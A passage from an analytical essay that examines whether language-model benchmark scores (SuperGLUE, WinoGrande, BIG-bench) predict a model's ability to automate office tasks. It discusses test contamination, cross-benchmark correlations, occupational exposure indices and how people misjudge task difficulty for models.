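Part of the gap on LAMA may be luck, because Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its score on the test questions. Either way, a few points is small compared with the inflation that fine-tuning can produce. Picking one of 16 prompts is equivalent to making four yes/no decisions, while fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network. Choosing a prompt can bring out something the model already does, but it can do little to create a new ability or a new shortcut. The inflation matters less to Finnveden,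 who used few-shot scores to estimate what a model had learned in general, than to an employer who hopes to automate a task from five examples.

Scores also vary with which examples are in the prompt. Perez and colleagues list GPT-3's score on WiC's development questions as 55.3%. In another run by Brown and colleagues, with different random examples, it scored 51.4%, and on the private test it scored 49.4%.

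### Test questions in the training data

A few-shot model's training data may include the test questions, because the data comes from web pages and many tests are on the web. Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tried to remove this overlap. They searched the data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a development or test question, and cut out each run with 200 characters on either side. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and training the model again would have cost too much, so they measured the remaining overlap after training.

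Their method is the usual starting point for detecting contamination, and the original Winograd set shows how it works:

1. Choose a length of run to search for. Brown and colleagues took the length of a short question in each test (one that only 5% of the questions fall below), but never less than 8 words for ordinary tests or more than 13. For Winograd this gave 9.
2. Strip out punctuation and capital letters, and look for every 9-word run from the test in all the training documents.
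3. Flag a question if any of its runs turns up. This flagged 164 of the 273 Winograd sentences and left 109 clean.
4. Compare the scores. GPT-3 got 90.2% of the flagged sentences right and 86.2% of the clean ones, for an overall score of 88.6%.

If GPT-3 had memorized the flagged sentences, it should have done much better on them. The difference is four points, but its standard error is also about four points, so it could easily be chance. When the team looked at the matches by hand, they found that 132 schemas really were in the training data, in a different format from the test. They marked the Winograd result with an asterisk. (Their text gives the share of flagged sentences as 45%, but the counts in their own table make it 60%.)

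The same comparison for other tests gave these results:

| Test | Questions flagged | Score on flagged | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 164 of 273 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| WSC | 42 of 104 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| RTE | 21 of 277 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| WiC | 49 of 638 | 53.1 | 51.3 |
| COPA | 3 of 100 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
| WinoGrande | 0 of 1,267 | – | 77.7 |

Copied test questions do not explain GPT-3's success on COPA, because it got 92.8% of the clean questions right. The largest drop on clean questions is on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but memorization may have little to do with it. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions crowd workers had copied from web pages were easier.

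The main weakness of comparing clean questions with flagged ones is that the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to contamination, which can hide a real effect or imitate one. A match may also be harmless. On three reading tests, the search of the training data flagged over 90% of the questions, but every match that the team inspected contained only the passage, without the questions and answers. The search also misses reworded or translated questions, and it requires access to the training data, which most companies keep private. Where the data are open, the search may find few copies, as it did for WinoGrande questions in *WinoWhat*.

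### Benchmark tasks as ordinary training material

A model can practise a task without seeing any of the test questions. This became common through instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it learns to follow instructions in general. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, a Google model called FLAN with 137 billion parameters.

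Wei and colleagues reused 62 existing datasets because writing thousands of new exercises would have been expensive. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, including entailment, reading comprehension and pronoun resolution. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn a question into an instruction. They used up to 30,000 examples from each dataset, whereas GPT-3 was given 32 examples of a SuperGLUE task.

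The copy of FLAN tested on entailment was trained only on other task clusters, without the entailment datasets or the similar paraphrase datasets, to keep the test fair. With no examples in its prompt, this copy still beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin on RTE and ANLI. Like GPT-3, it read text only from left to right, so reading in one direction cannot be the whole reason for GPT-3's poor entailment scores. Instruction tuning helped much less on tasks that are already text prediction. FLAN beat the same model without the tuning on only three of seven common-sense and pronoun tests in which the model completes a sentence.

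This pattern fits the researcher's account quite well. GPT-3 had been weakest on tasks that looked unlike ordinary text, and training on many explicit tasks helped most with those. The researcher had also described such training as no longer being language modelling.

FLAN's entailment score counts as a test on an unfamiliar type of task only because clusters of tasks were left out of its training. A company that wants the best product has little reason to leave any out. Once a model has trained on thousands of entailment questions, it is no longer a few-shot learner of entailment in the sense the term had in 2020, even if the test prompt contains no examples.

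### Looking for task contamination

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes training data that contains test questions from training data that contains training examples for the same task. Li and Flanigan looked for such training examples in twelve models from 2020 to 2023, using 16 classification tests that included RTE, COPA, CB, WiC and BoolQ. They searched the training data where it was public, asked models to write out examples of a task, and compared scores on tests released before and after each model's training data was collected. On another task, which requires generated text, they checked whether a model's answers matched the dataset word for word.

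Later versions of GPT-3 could produce training examples for every older test. The first instruction-following version could do so for RTE and CB, the next also for WiC, and the one after that also for COPA and BoolQ. The original GPT-3 could not follow such a request, so its failure to produce any is uninformative. Across all the models, scores on tests that predated the training data were more likely than scores on later tests to beat a program that always gives the most common answer. Fine-tuned models' scores showed no trend with release date, so the newer tests were not harder in general.

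In 51 combinations of a model and a test, the test came after the training data and the model could not produce examples of the task. In just one of these, the model did significantly better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. Taken at face value, this would mean that models mostly lacked the few-shot ability they appeared to have on such tests.

This evidence is limited because only four of the 51 combinations involve the two newest OpenAI models in the study. Most of the rest involve older or open models, and the open ones scored close to what they would get by always giving the most common answer, even on old tests they could have seen. Asking a model to produce examples from a dataset can also wrongly suggest that it has seen them. Li and Flanigan do not require an exact match with the dataset, and a capable model might invent a decent entailment question from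 a description, as a person could.

Li and Flanigan's inspection of training data also gave mixed results. Vicuna, a model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, had 33 examples of RTE in its fine-tuning data and scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than the model it was built from. But it also gained 10.3 points on StrategyQA, for which they found no examples, and lost 23.2 on CB. Li and Flanigan show convincingly that many models had been trained on examples of these tasks, but they acknowledge that the extent of the effect on scores is unknown.

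### Scores that still support the premise

Benchmark questions can be treated as a fair sample only if the model has seen few of them. GPT-3's results on COPA, RTE, WiC and WinoGrande come closest to meeting this condition. The overlap search flagged few or none of their questions, and the choice of prompt probably added no more than a few points. Some doubt remains because Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for development and test questions but not for the tasks' training examples. GPT-3's result on the original Winograd set deserves less weight, though it still scored a strong 86.2% on the sentences the search did not flag.

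These scores also come from a model that had not solved SuperGLUE. DeBERTa passed the human average, but only after fine-tuning. Finnveden's forecast requires a model that reaches human scores on almost every test after seeing only a few examples of each. An instruction-tuned model may reach those scores, but its results meet the condition only if its developer left similar datasets out of training, as Wei and colleagues did.

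SuperGLUE scores from other instruction-tuned models are better treated as fine-tuned scores, with an unknown amount of inflation. The inflation may be smaller than in ordinary fine-tuning, because a shortcut that works on one dataset is less useful to a model trained on sixty. But if each dataset has its own typical instructions, the model could still learn which shortcut goes with which wording.

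Writing new questions of an old type solves only part of the problem. A hundred new Winograd sentences would expose a model that had memorized the originals, but not one that had trained on 40,000 similar sentences from WinoGrande. To restore the condition of 2020, testers need a type of task that the model has not trained on. Brown and colleagues did this on a small scale when they made up words such as "yalubalu", defined as a vegetable that looks like a big pumpkin, and asked GPT-3 to use each in a sentence. All five of its sentences were at least plausible.

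A company's own records can serve the same purpose. Amir's old scheduling emails are probably not on the web, and few public datasets resemble them. But the emails may not stay unseen once somebody uses them for testing. Li and Flanigan found signs of contamination in later GPT models for a financial dataset released after the cutoff for those models' training data. They suspect that the dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 on it before its release, and that OpenAI then trained on those inputs.

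## Whether success on one language task predicts success on another

Finnveden's second premise is that a model able to answer a benchmark's questions can also answer other language questions of similar difficulty. GPT-3 scored 92.0 on COPA but only 49.4 on WiC, which seems to count against this premise. However, one model's scores can't show whether improvement on one task usually comes with improvement on others, so researchers compare many models on many tasks.

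### How factor analysis works

The basic measurement is the correlation between models' scores on two tests. It is 1 if the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in scores on one test that a forecaster could predict from scores on the other.

Psychologists have studied such correlations since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence lay behind all the scores. Factor analysis is the family of methods that grew out of this idea. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among a large number of tests. A close relative, principal component analysis, works like this:

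1. Give every model every test, and rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With K tests, the total variance is then K.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component, and its variance divided by K is the share of variance it explains.
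4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continue in the same way.

If every pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With four tests, that is 92.5% if the correlations are 0.9 and 25% if the tests are uncorrelated. A large first component therefore provides little information beyond the high correlations themselves.

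Correlated scores across language tasks do not prove that the models have a single underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the positive correlations Spearman found between test scores could arise if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them.

### One factor or several

Burnell, Hao and colleagues published an early study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language benchmarks. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word of ordinary text).

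Some of the groupings support Finnveden. Answering questions about a passage, summarizing news and judging the sentiment of a film review all fell under the comprehension factor, despite their different formats. BoolQ and QuAC did too, although the SuperGLUE team had rejected QuAC, a set of conversations, because its format was too different.

Skill at predicting text did not guarantee skill at other tasks. In Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX had the highest language modeling scores but mediocre scores on the other two factors. Instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning and worse language modeling. Burnell and colleagues call the model's statistical fit "somewhat poor", as one would expect with only 29 language models. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave similar factors.

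Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found evidence of one dominant factor in a much larger sample. They used public leaderboard results for 591 models on 12 tests, after removing near-duplicates. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests given to people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

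Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern in 77 models without instruction tuning. On eight benchmarks, including WinoGrande, the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the top three together explained about 97%.

The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. HELM included pure text prediction, which formed a separate factor, while the other two sets didn't include it. Burnell and colleagues also looked for several factors that could correlate, and the factors they found correlated moderately. Correlated factors and a strong general factor can describe much the same data.

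### What an average correlation means for a forecast

A correlation of 0.73 between two tests leaves a lot of uncertainty about how any one model will score. On a typical test in Ilić and Gignac's sample, the models' scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Predicting these scores from scores on another test would leave errors with a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.73²), or about 14 points.

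The uncertainty also depends heavily on the pair of tests. In the same sample, WinoGrande scores had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. The typical error in predicting HellaSwag scores from WinoGrande scores would be about 7 points. WinoGrande's correlation with a set of elementary mathematics questions was only 0.47. The typical error in predicting those mathematics scores would be about 15 points, hardly better than the 17 points without using WinoGrande.

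Finnveden's premise is therefore better supported for tasks that closely resemble the benchmark than for language tasks in general. These correlations don't show whether a scheduling assistant's work is more like HellaSwag or more like arithmetic, so forecasters have to use their own judgement.

### Studies of newer models

More recent data show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings on newer benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch also publishes a capability index that combines 39 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one numerical scale.

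Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single index leaves out. The first component of the underlying data explained about half the variance. A second, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models good at operating software and carrying out long tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, were at the other. This small component matters for forecasting office work, because an assistant has to operate a calendar but not do advanced mathematics.

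Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened over time. On a group of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering.

The evidence for this decline is thin. With four models and four tests, even random scores would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, so the later figure is compatible with almost any degree of specialization. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. He also notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis once all the leading models score near the maximum, because there are no differences left to correlate. This is also true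 of SuperGLUE, whose correlations with other tests come from the years before models solved it.

### Why release dates raise the correlations

Most of these samples mix old and new models, and newer models tend to be better at everything. This alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose that among models released in the same year, scores on a pronoun test and an arithmetic test are unrelated, but both rise every year. If differences between years account for 80% of the variance on each test, and the yearly average scores rise in proportion to each other, the correlation over the whole period will be 0.8. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results spread over many years tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

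If models' scores on pronoun tests and their scheduling ability have risen together for years, a further rise in one is some reason to expect a rise in the other, whatever the cause. Such a correlation may therefore be useful to a forecaster, though it is almost no help to an employer choosing between two current models.

How long success on one language task will keep predicting success on another depends on why the two are related. Epoch's post on the second component describes two possibilities, which would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers have the money and data to work on all of them at once.

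If language abilities are deeply connected, a model that does well on the benchmarks will probably also do well on a task nobody has worked on, such as handling scheduling emails. If the connection is contingent on what developers train for, somebody has to collect scheduling data first. Epoch AI takes the existence of a second component in benchmark scores as weak evidence for the contingent view, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data as stronger evidence. It suggests testing the question with an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on, but outsiders can't confirm that a benchmark qualifies because they don't know what the models have trained on.

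### Predicting scores that researchers have hidden

A more direct test of the premise is to hide some scores and try to predict them from the rest. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* with BIG-bench, a collection of tasks contributed by many researchers. They had 56,143 results covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families, and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of examples in the prompt.

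The network explained over 95% of the variance in scores hidden at random, with a typical error below 5 points out of 100. This test was easy because the network might have seen the same model's score on the same task with one more example in the prompt. In the hardest version, the network saw no results for a chosen group of model families on a chosen group of tasks, and it still explained 86% of the variance in those scores.

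Even then, the network's training data included other model families' results on the hidden tasks. The network could learn which tasks were hard for all models, and a good part of the 86% may come from learning each task's usual score. Ye and colleagues also found that overestimates were a common error, including predictions of sudden jumps in ability that did not occur.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) instead predicted performance from the amount of computation used in training. The study fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of smaller models and checked it against larger ones. Predictions of average scores over many tasks were off by about 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation. The error was below 10% for over half of the individual tasks, but it was far larger for some, particularly those with multiple-choice scoring.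 An employer usually wants to automate one particular task, so the less reliable predictions for individual tasks are the relevant ones.

Ruan and colleagues came closest to predicting something like a job. They looked at two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions over many rounds. Their method had three steps:

1. Reduce each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to a few principal components.
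2. Using only the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve that relates these components to the agent score.
3. Read off the curve's prediction for the strongest models, including GPT-4, and compare it with their real scores.

The predictions were accurate, even though the weaker models had scored more than 10 points lower. This is good evidence that scores on short questions can help predict performance on longer work. HumanEval, a programming test, had a lot of weight in the fitted curves, so the useful information did not come mainly from tests of pronouns and common sense. The team also published some predictions for other tasks in advance, and these were accurate for models released over the following months.

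All three studies relied on some existing results for the task they were predicting. Ye and colleagues had results from other model families, Epoch from smaller models, and Ruan and colleagues from weaker ones. None predicted performance on a task that no model had attempted. Finnveden's premise requires that kind of prediction, because a forecaster is supposed to extrapolate from solved benchmarks to a new task by judging its difficulty, without running a trial.

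Burnell and colleagues suggest that their factors could predict performance on untested tasks, but only for someone who already knows which abilities those tasks require. Their data show that these abilities can be hard to guess. For example, one of their two methods did not assign questions from the law school admission test to any factor, though one would expect these questions to depend on reasoning.

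### Correlation and threshold

A correlation describes how models rank and how evenly their scores are spaced, so it would not change if every score on one test fell by 50 points. A manager needs to know whether a model is good enough, which depends on how high its scores are.

In this invented example, four models are tested on a benchmark and then on two office tasks. A manager will hand a task to a model only if the model gets at least 98% of cases right.

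| Model | Benchmark | Sorting emails by topic | Rescheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 93% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 96% | 30% |
| D | 90% | 99% | 40% |

The benchmark has a correlation of exactly 1 with both tasks. Model D can take over the sorting, but no model is close to being able to reschedule meetings. If the straight line continues, even a model with a perfect benchmark score would get only 50% of the rescheduling right, and the benchmark could not measure any improvement beyond that.

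Gaps in scores like this also occur between real tests. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI and 44.4% on the third round of ANLI, although both test entailment.

A forecaster needs a curve for each task to convert a general score into an expected score on that task. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark in its index, using the models tested on it. Some curves are steep, so a small gain in general capability produces a large gain in the benchmark score, while others rise slowly.

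Amir's company could do the same on a small scale by running several models of different strengths on 200 old scheduling emails, plotting the results against the models' general capability, and estimating how capable a model would have to be to reach 98%. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough for their curves. The estimate would still be rough if every model tested was far below the threshold, because the steepest part of the curve might lie beyond the data. But the company would have measured how general capability relates to success on its emails, so it would no longer need to assume that success on one task carries over to another.

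### Tasks that never became benchmarks

The correlations also cover only tasks that somebody turned into a benchmark. Ye and colleagues caution that BIG-bench's tasks come from the research community and may not reflect what people use models for. The missing tasks probably differ systematically from the benchmarked ones, because benchmark designers favor tasks with simple outputs. The researcher who disputed Finnveden's argument pointed out that in customer service, the number of possible command sequences grows exponentially with the number of things the company's software can do.

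Two multiple-choice tests may correlate highly partly because they share that format. So a correlation of 0.73 among existing benchmarks is more likely to overstate than understate the correlation between a typical benchmark and a typical office task.

Success on one language task can fail to carry over to another, as happened with the Penn Treebank. Programs solved the task of diagramming its sentences but could not use the diagrams to work out what the sentences meant. Researchers needed further tasks and models for that.

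Finnveden could reply that these programs had learned only one task, whereas his premise concerns a general model tested few-shot. The researcher anticipated a similar objection by turning to BERT, a more general model. Some people concluded that BERT understands syntax because developers can train it to produce fairly accurate sentence diagrams, but its decisions on other tasks often don't depend on syntax in the right way. The BERT model that failed McCoy and colleagues' sentences with two people swapped is a clear example.

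Finnveden could partly answer this objection with the same experiment, because extra training on similar sentences fixed the problem. The fine-tuning he expected developers to do for each job may also get a model to use information it had ignored. But a developer has to know about the problem first, and a high score on sentence diagrams would have suggested that there wasn't one.

### From benchmarks to occupations through abilities

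Economists have tried to work around the shortage of realistic benchmarks by using human abilities to link existing benchmarks to jobs. If AI is making progress on reading comprehension tests, and a job requires written comprehension, they treat the job as exposed to AI even if nobody has built a test of that job.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built the best-known index of this type. In "Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence" (2021), they started from ten applications of AI, including reading comprehension, translation, image recognition and strategy games. They took a list of 52 human abilities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked crowd workers whether each application was related to each ability. The calculation has two parts:

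- The exposure of ability j is A_j = Σ_i x_ij, where x_ij is the relatedness of application i to ability j, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The exposure of occupation k is Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk), where L_jk is the level of ability j that the occupation requires and I_jk is the ability's importance to it.

Suppose a clerk's job needs only two abilities. Written comprehension has an exposure of 5, and the clerk needs it at level 4 with importance 4. Finger dexterity has an exposure of 1, and the clerk needs it at level 2 with importance 2. The job's exposure is (5 × 16 + 1 × 4)/(16 + 4), or 4.2.

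The index is an average, so a high figure for one ability can make up for a low figure for another, which often isn't possible in real work. If a clerk has to sort paper forms by hand, a system that reads perfectly but cannot pick up paper will not replace the clerk, even though the index puts the job close to the maximum for its abilities.

The 2021 formula uses no benchmark scores. A 2018 version weighted each application by how fast its benchmark results had improved, but the 2021 version weights all ten equally. Felten and colleagues also leave open whether AI would replace workers in an exposed occupation or help them. Their index can therefore rank occupations, but like a correlation, it has no threshold at which a model becomes able to do the work. When they recalculated it for language modeling alone in 2023, telemarketers ranked as the most exposed, followed by several kinds of university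 teachers.

Songül Tolan and colleagues made a more detailed map in "Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI" (2021), connecting 328 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 59 general work tasks, such as those workers report in surveys. Using abilities as the link let them estimate exposure even for tasks that nobody had designed an AI system to do. However, they measured the amount of research activity around each benchmark, not how well models scored on it, so an unsolved problem that attracts a lot of research can count for more than a solved one researchers have abandoned.

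Both methods assume that categories of human ability also fit machines. Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests into four categories from a standard theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. The model built on these categories gave impossible results (negative variances), and the tests of reading and knowledge ended up sharing one factor. Burnell and colleagues found that two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly related to their reasoning factor. People who are good at one of these tasks are usually good at the others in the same category, but this may not be true of machines.

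In "Artificial Intelligence and Jobs" (2022), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues used online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to 2018 to compare Felten's index and two similar ones with what employers did. Workplaces whose jobs were more exposed to AI advertised more positions requiring AI skills and cut back on other hiring. Across whole occupations and industries, they could not detect any effect of exposure on employment or wages. The hiring results suggest that the indices give some indication of where companies adopt AI, but they do not show which tasks the systems could do. The data end before GPT-3, so they cannot show whether the indices work for language models.

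## Judging whether a new task is as hard as a solved one

Finnveden's third premise is that people can judge without systematic error which questions are similarly difficult. The premise involves both apparent difficulty, which is how hard a question looks to a person, and model difficulty, which is how hard it is for a given model, measured by how often the model fails.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how much a task's difficulty for a person can differ from its difficulty for a model. Asked to count the letters in a string of 30, GPT-4 correctly answered 30, but it also answered 30 for a string of 29. The two tasks look equally hard to a person, but the number 30 appears in ordinary text much more often than 29.

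Many studies use a third quantity, the share of people who get a question wrong, because examination boards record it. This share is only a rough substitute for apparent difficulty, since a trick question can look easy even though most people get it wrong.

### Finnveden's claim that the errors balance

Finnveden claimed that if two questions are equally hard for a model, he is equally likely to rate either one as harder. His judgements would then be noisy but unbiased.

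This claim is about how equally hard questions will look. A forecaster has to reason in the other direction, from two tasks that look equally hard, such as a benchmark and an office chore, to how hard the chore really is. She also knows that the model has solved the benchmark and hasn't yet tried the chore. Since a model is more likely to solve a benchmark that happens to be easy for it, she has a reason to expect the chore to be harder for the model than the benchmark was.

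### How a solved benchmark breaks the symmetry

Suppose a group of tasks all look equally hard, but each one's true difficulty for models is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A model's ability is unknown and equally likely to be any of the same five values. The model solves every task whose difficulty is at or below its ability, so a model of ability 3 solves 60% of the tasks.

Before the forecaster has any results, the model's chance of solving a new task is the average of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, or 60%. When the model solves a benchmark, high abilities become more likely. The forecaster multiplies the starting chance of each ability by the chance that a model of that ability would solve the benchmark, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%.

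| Ability | Share of tasks it solves | Chance of this ability at the start | After one solved benchmark | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% | 70.6% |
| **Chance of solving a new task** | | **60%** | **73%** | **93%** |

One solved benchmark therefore raises the forecast from 60% to 73%. A forecaster who concludes that the model can do the new task because it looks no harder than the benchmark is in effect forecasting 100%.

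When a model solves the benchmark, the forecaster learns something about the benchmark's difficulty but not the new task's, so she can no longer assume that the two are equally hard on average. Before the result, each had an average difficulty of 3, and the new task was as likely to be harder than the benchmark as to be easier (40% each). After the result, the benchmark's average difficulty falls to 2.33 while the new task's stays at 3, and the new task is twice as likely to be harder (53%) as to be easier (27%). This happens even though the forecaster's ability to judge difficulty hasn't changed.

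More solved benchmarks make this bias smaller. If the model solves all five benchmarks, their average difficulty is 2.8, because a model that solves everything is probably strong enough to solve hard tasks. This supports the requirement in Finnveden's forecast that a model succeed on almost every test, not just one or two.

A forecaster has to count failures as well as successes. If the model solved five benchmarks and failed five others, the chance that it will solve a new task is 50%. Someone who heard only about the five successes and took them for the whole record would put the chance at 93%. This error is easy to make because announcements of new models tend to emphasize successes.

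### What the example assumes

The example assumes that a single ability governs all the tasks and that their difficulties are independent. The correlations between benchmarks suggest that a single ability is only a rough approximation. The table shows how the forecast changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | After one solved benchmark | After five |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 73% | 93% |
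| The new task needs an unrelated ability | 60% | 60% |
| The benchmarks all share one unknown difficulty | 73% | 73% |
| There is an even chance that the new task is exactly as hard as one of the solved benchmarks | 87% | 96% |
| Every benchmark has a difficulty of 4 or 5 | 93% | 99% |

Solved benchmarks, however many there are, don't help forecast the automation of a new task that needs an unrelated ability. A second solved benchmark also adds no evidence if it is hard for the same reason as the first, perhaps because the two have similar formats and come from similar sources.

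The last two assumptions favor Finnveden. People may judge difficulty well enough that tasks which look as hard as the benchmark often are. Benchmark designers may also have picked tasks unusually hard for models, as the SuperGLUE team did when it dropped the tasks BERT already did well. But the team also excluded messy inputs and complicated outputs, and these may make office work harder than the benchmark in ways BERT's scores would not show.

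The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain. The example shows only that balanced errors of judgement can still produce a biased forecast. To correct the forecast, researchers would need to know how well apparent difficulty tracks difficulty for models, which they can measure.

### How people generalize from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections, one of exam-style questions on subjects from law to mathematics and the other of tasks designed to be hard for language models.

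For most random pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues steered the survey towards pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses in total. People seem to extrapolate mainly between questions they see as related.

They also do so predictably. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT to predict from the text of two questions whether a respondent would revise the estimate. Given one case with a revision and one without, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% for a program given only whether the model's earlier answer was right. This matters for Finnveden's premise because errors that follow a common pattern may not cancel out over many comparisons.

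BERT's predictions suggest that people react more to failures than to successes. On average, it gave a 46% chance that a person would revise the estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. Reacting more to failures may be reasonable, since in the worked example a failed benchmark lowers the forecast by 20 points, from 60% to 40%, while a solved one raises it by 13 points, to 73%.

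Some of the expectations were badly wrong, however. Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out where one football player ended up after a series of position changes. People then became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem about another player, but it got that one wrong. Llama 2 also solved an economics problem about saving and spending but failed a line of basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues point out that such expectations can make a better model do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has tried both might give the first model only arithmetic and the second all kinds of mathematics. The second model can do everything the first can, but it will make more mistakes because the user gives it questions it can't answer.

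They looked for this effect by comparing BERT's estimates of people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. They then gave wrong answers 99 times the weight of right ones, to represent a user who gives a model a question only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly. With this weighting, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came first, at 0.392.

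This reversal is smaller than it sounds. With such heavy weights, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's answers to the questions it gets wrong. On average, people would be a little over 60% confident that those answers would be right, for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. It is more worrying that their confidence was misplaced for every model, by about the same amount. The study also showed people only one earlier answer, while a manager who has used an assistant for months has seen thousands.

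### Tasks that look easy and are not

A model can still make mistakes when a manager gives it only tasks that look very easy. Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied how model accuracy relates to task difficulty in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study from Universitat Politècnica de València, models were less accurate on tasks that people consider difficult, so apparent difficulty was a useful guide. But the models also made mistakes on simple tasks, and there was no level of difficulty at which users could rely on them completely. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks.

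The study also found that people often accepted wrong answers as correct, even when they had the option to say they weren't sure. Anyone who learns about a model by using it will count some failures as successes and become too optimistic about similar tasks.

Outside experts questioned how far these results apply. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objected that some of the tasks, such as anagrams and additions, are particularly hard for language models and not what most people use them for. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that the models dated from 2023. He tried some of the study's example prompts on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4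 had failed. According to the university's press release, the mismatch persisted in o1. An informal trial on a few prompts can't settle whether it did, and both statements could be true if o1 made fewer errors on easy tasks but still made some.

*Embers of Autoregression* offers an explanation of why some tasks that look easy are hard for models. McCoy and colleagues expected that learning to predict internet text would affect how well models do even on tasks with one definite answer. They predicted better performance when the task is common in that text, when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text too. They confirmed this on eleven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

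| Task | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer is a likely sentence | 51% | The answer is an unlikely one | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% | The answer is an unlikely one | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common rules | 42% | Rare rules | 23% |
| Write in a simple cipher | The input is a likely sentence | 21% | The input is an unlikely one | 11% |

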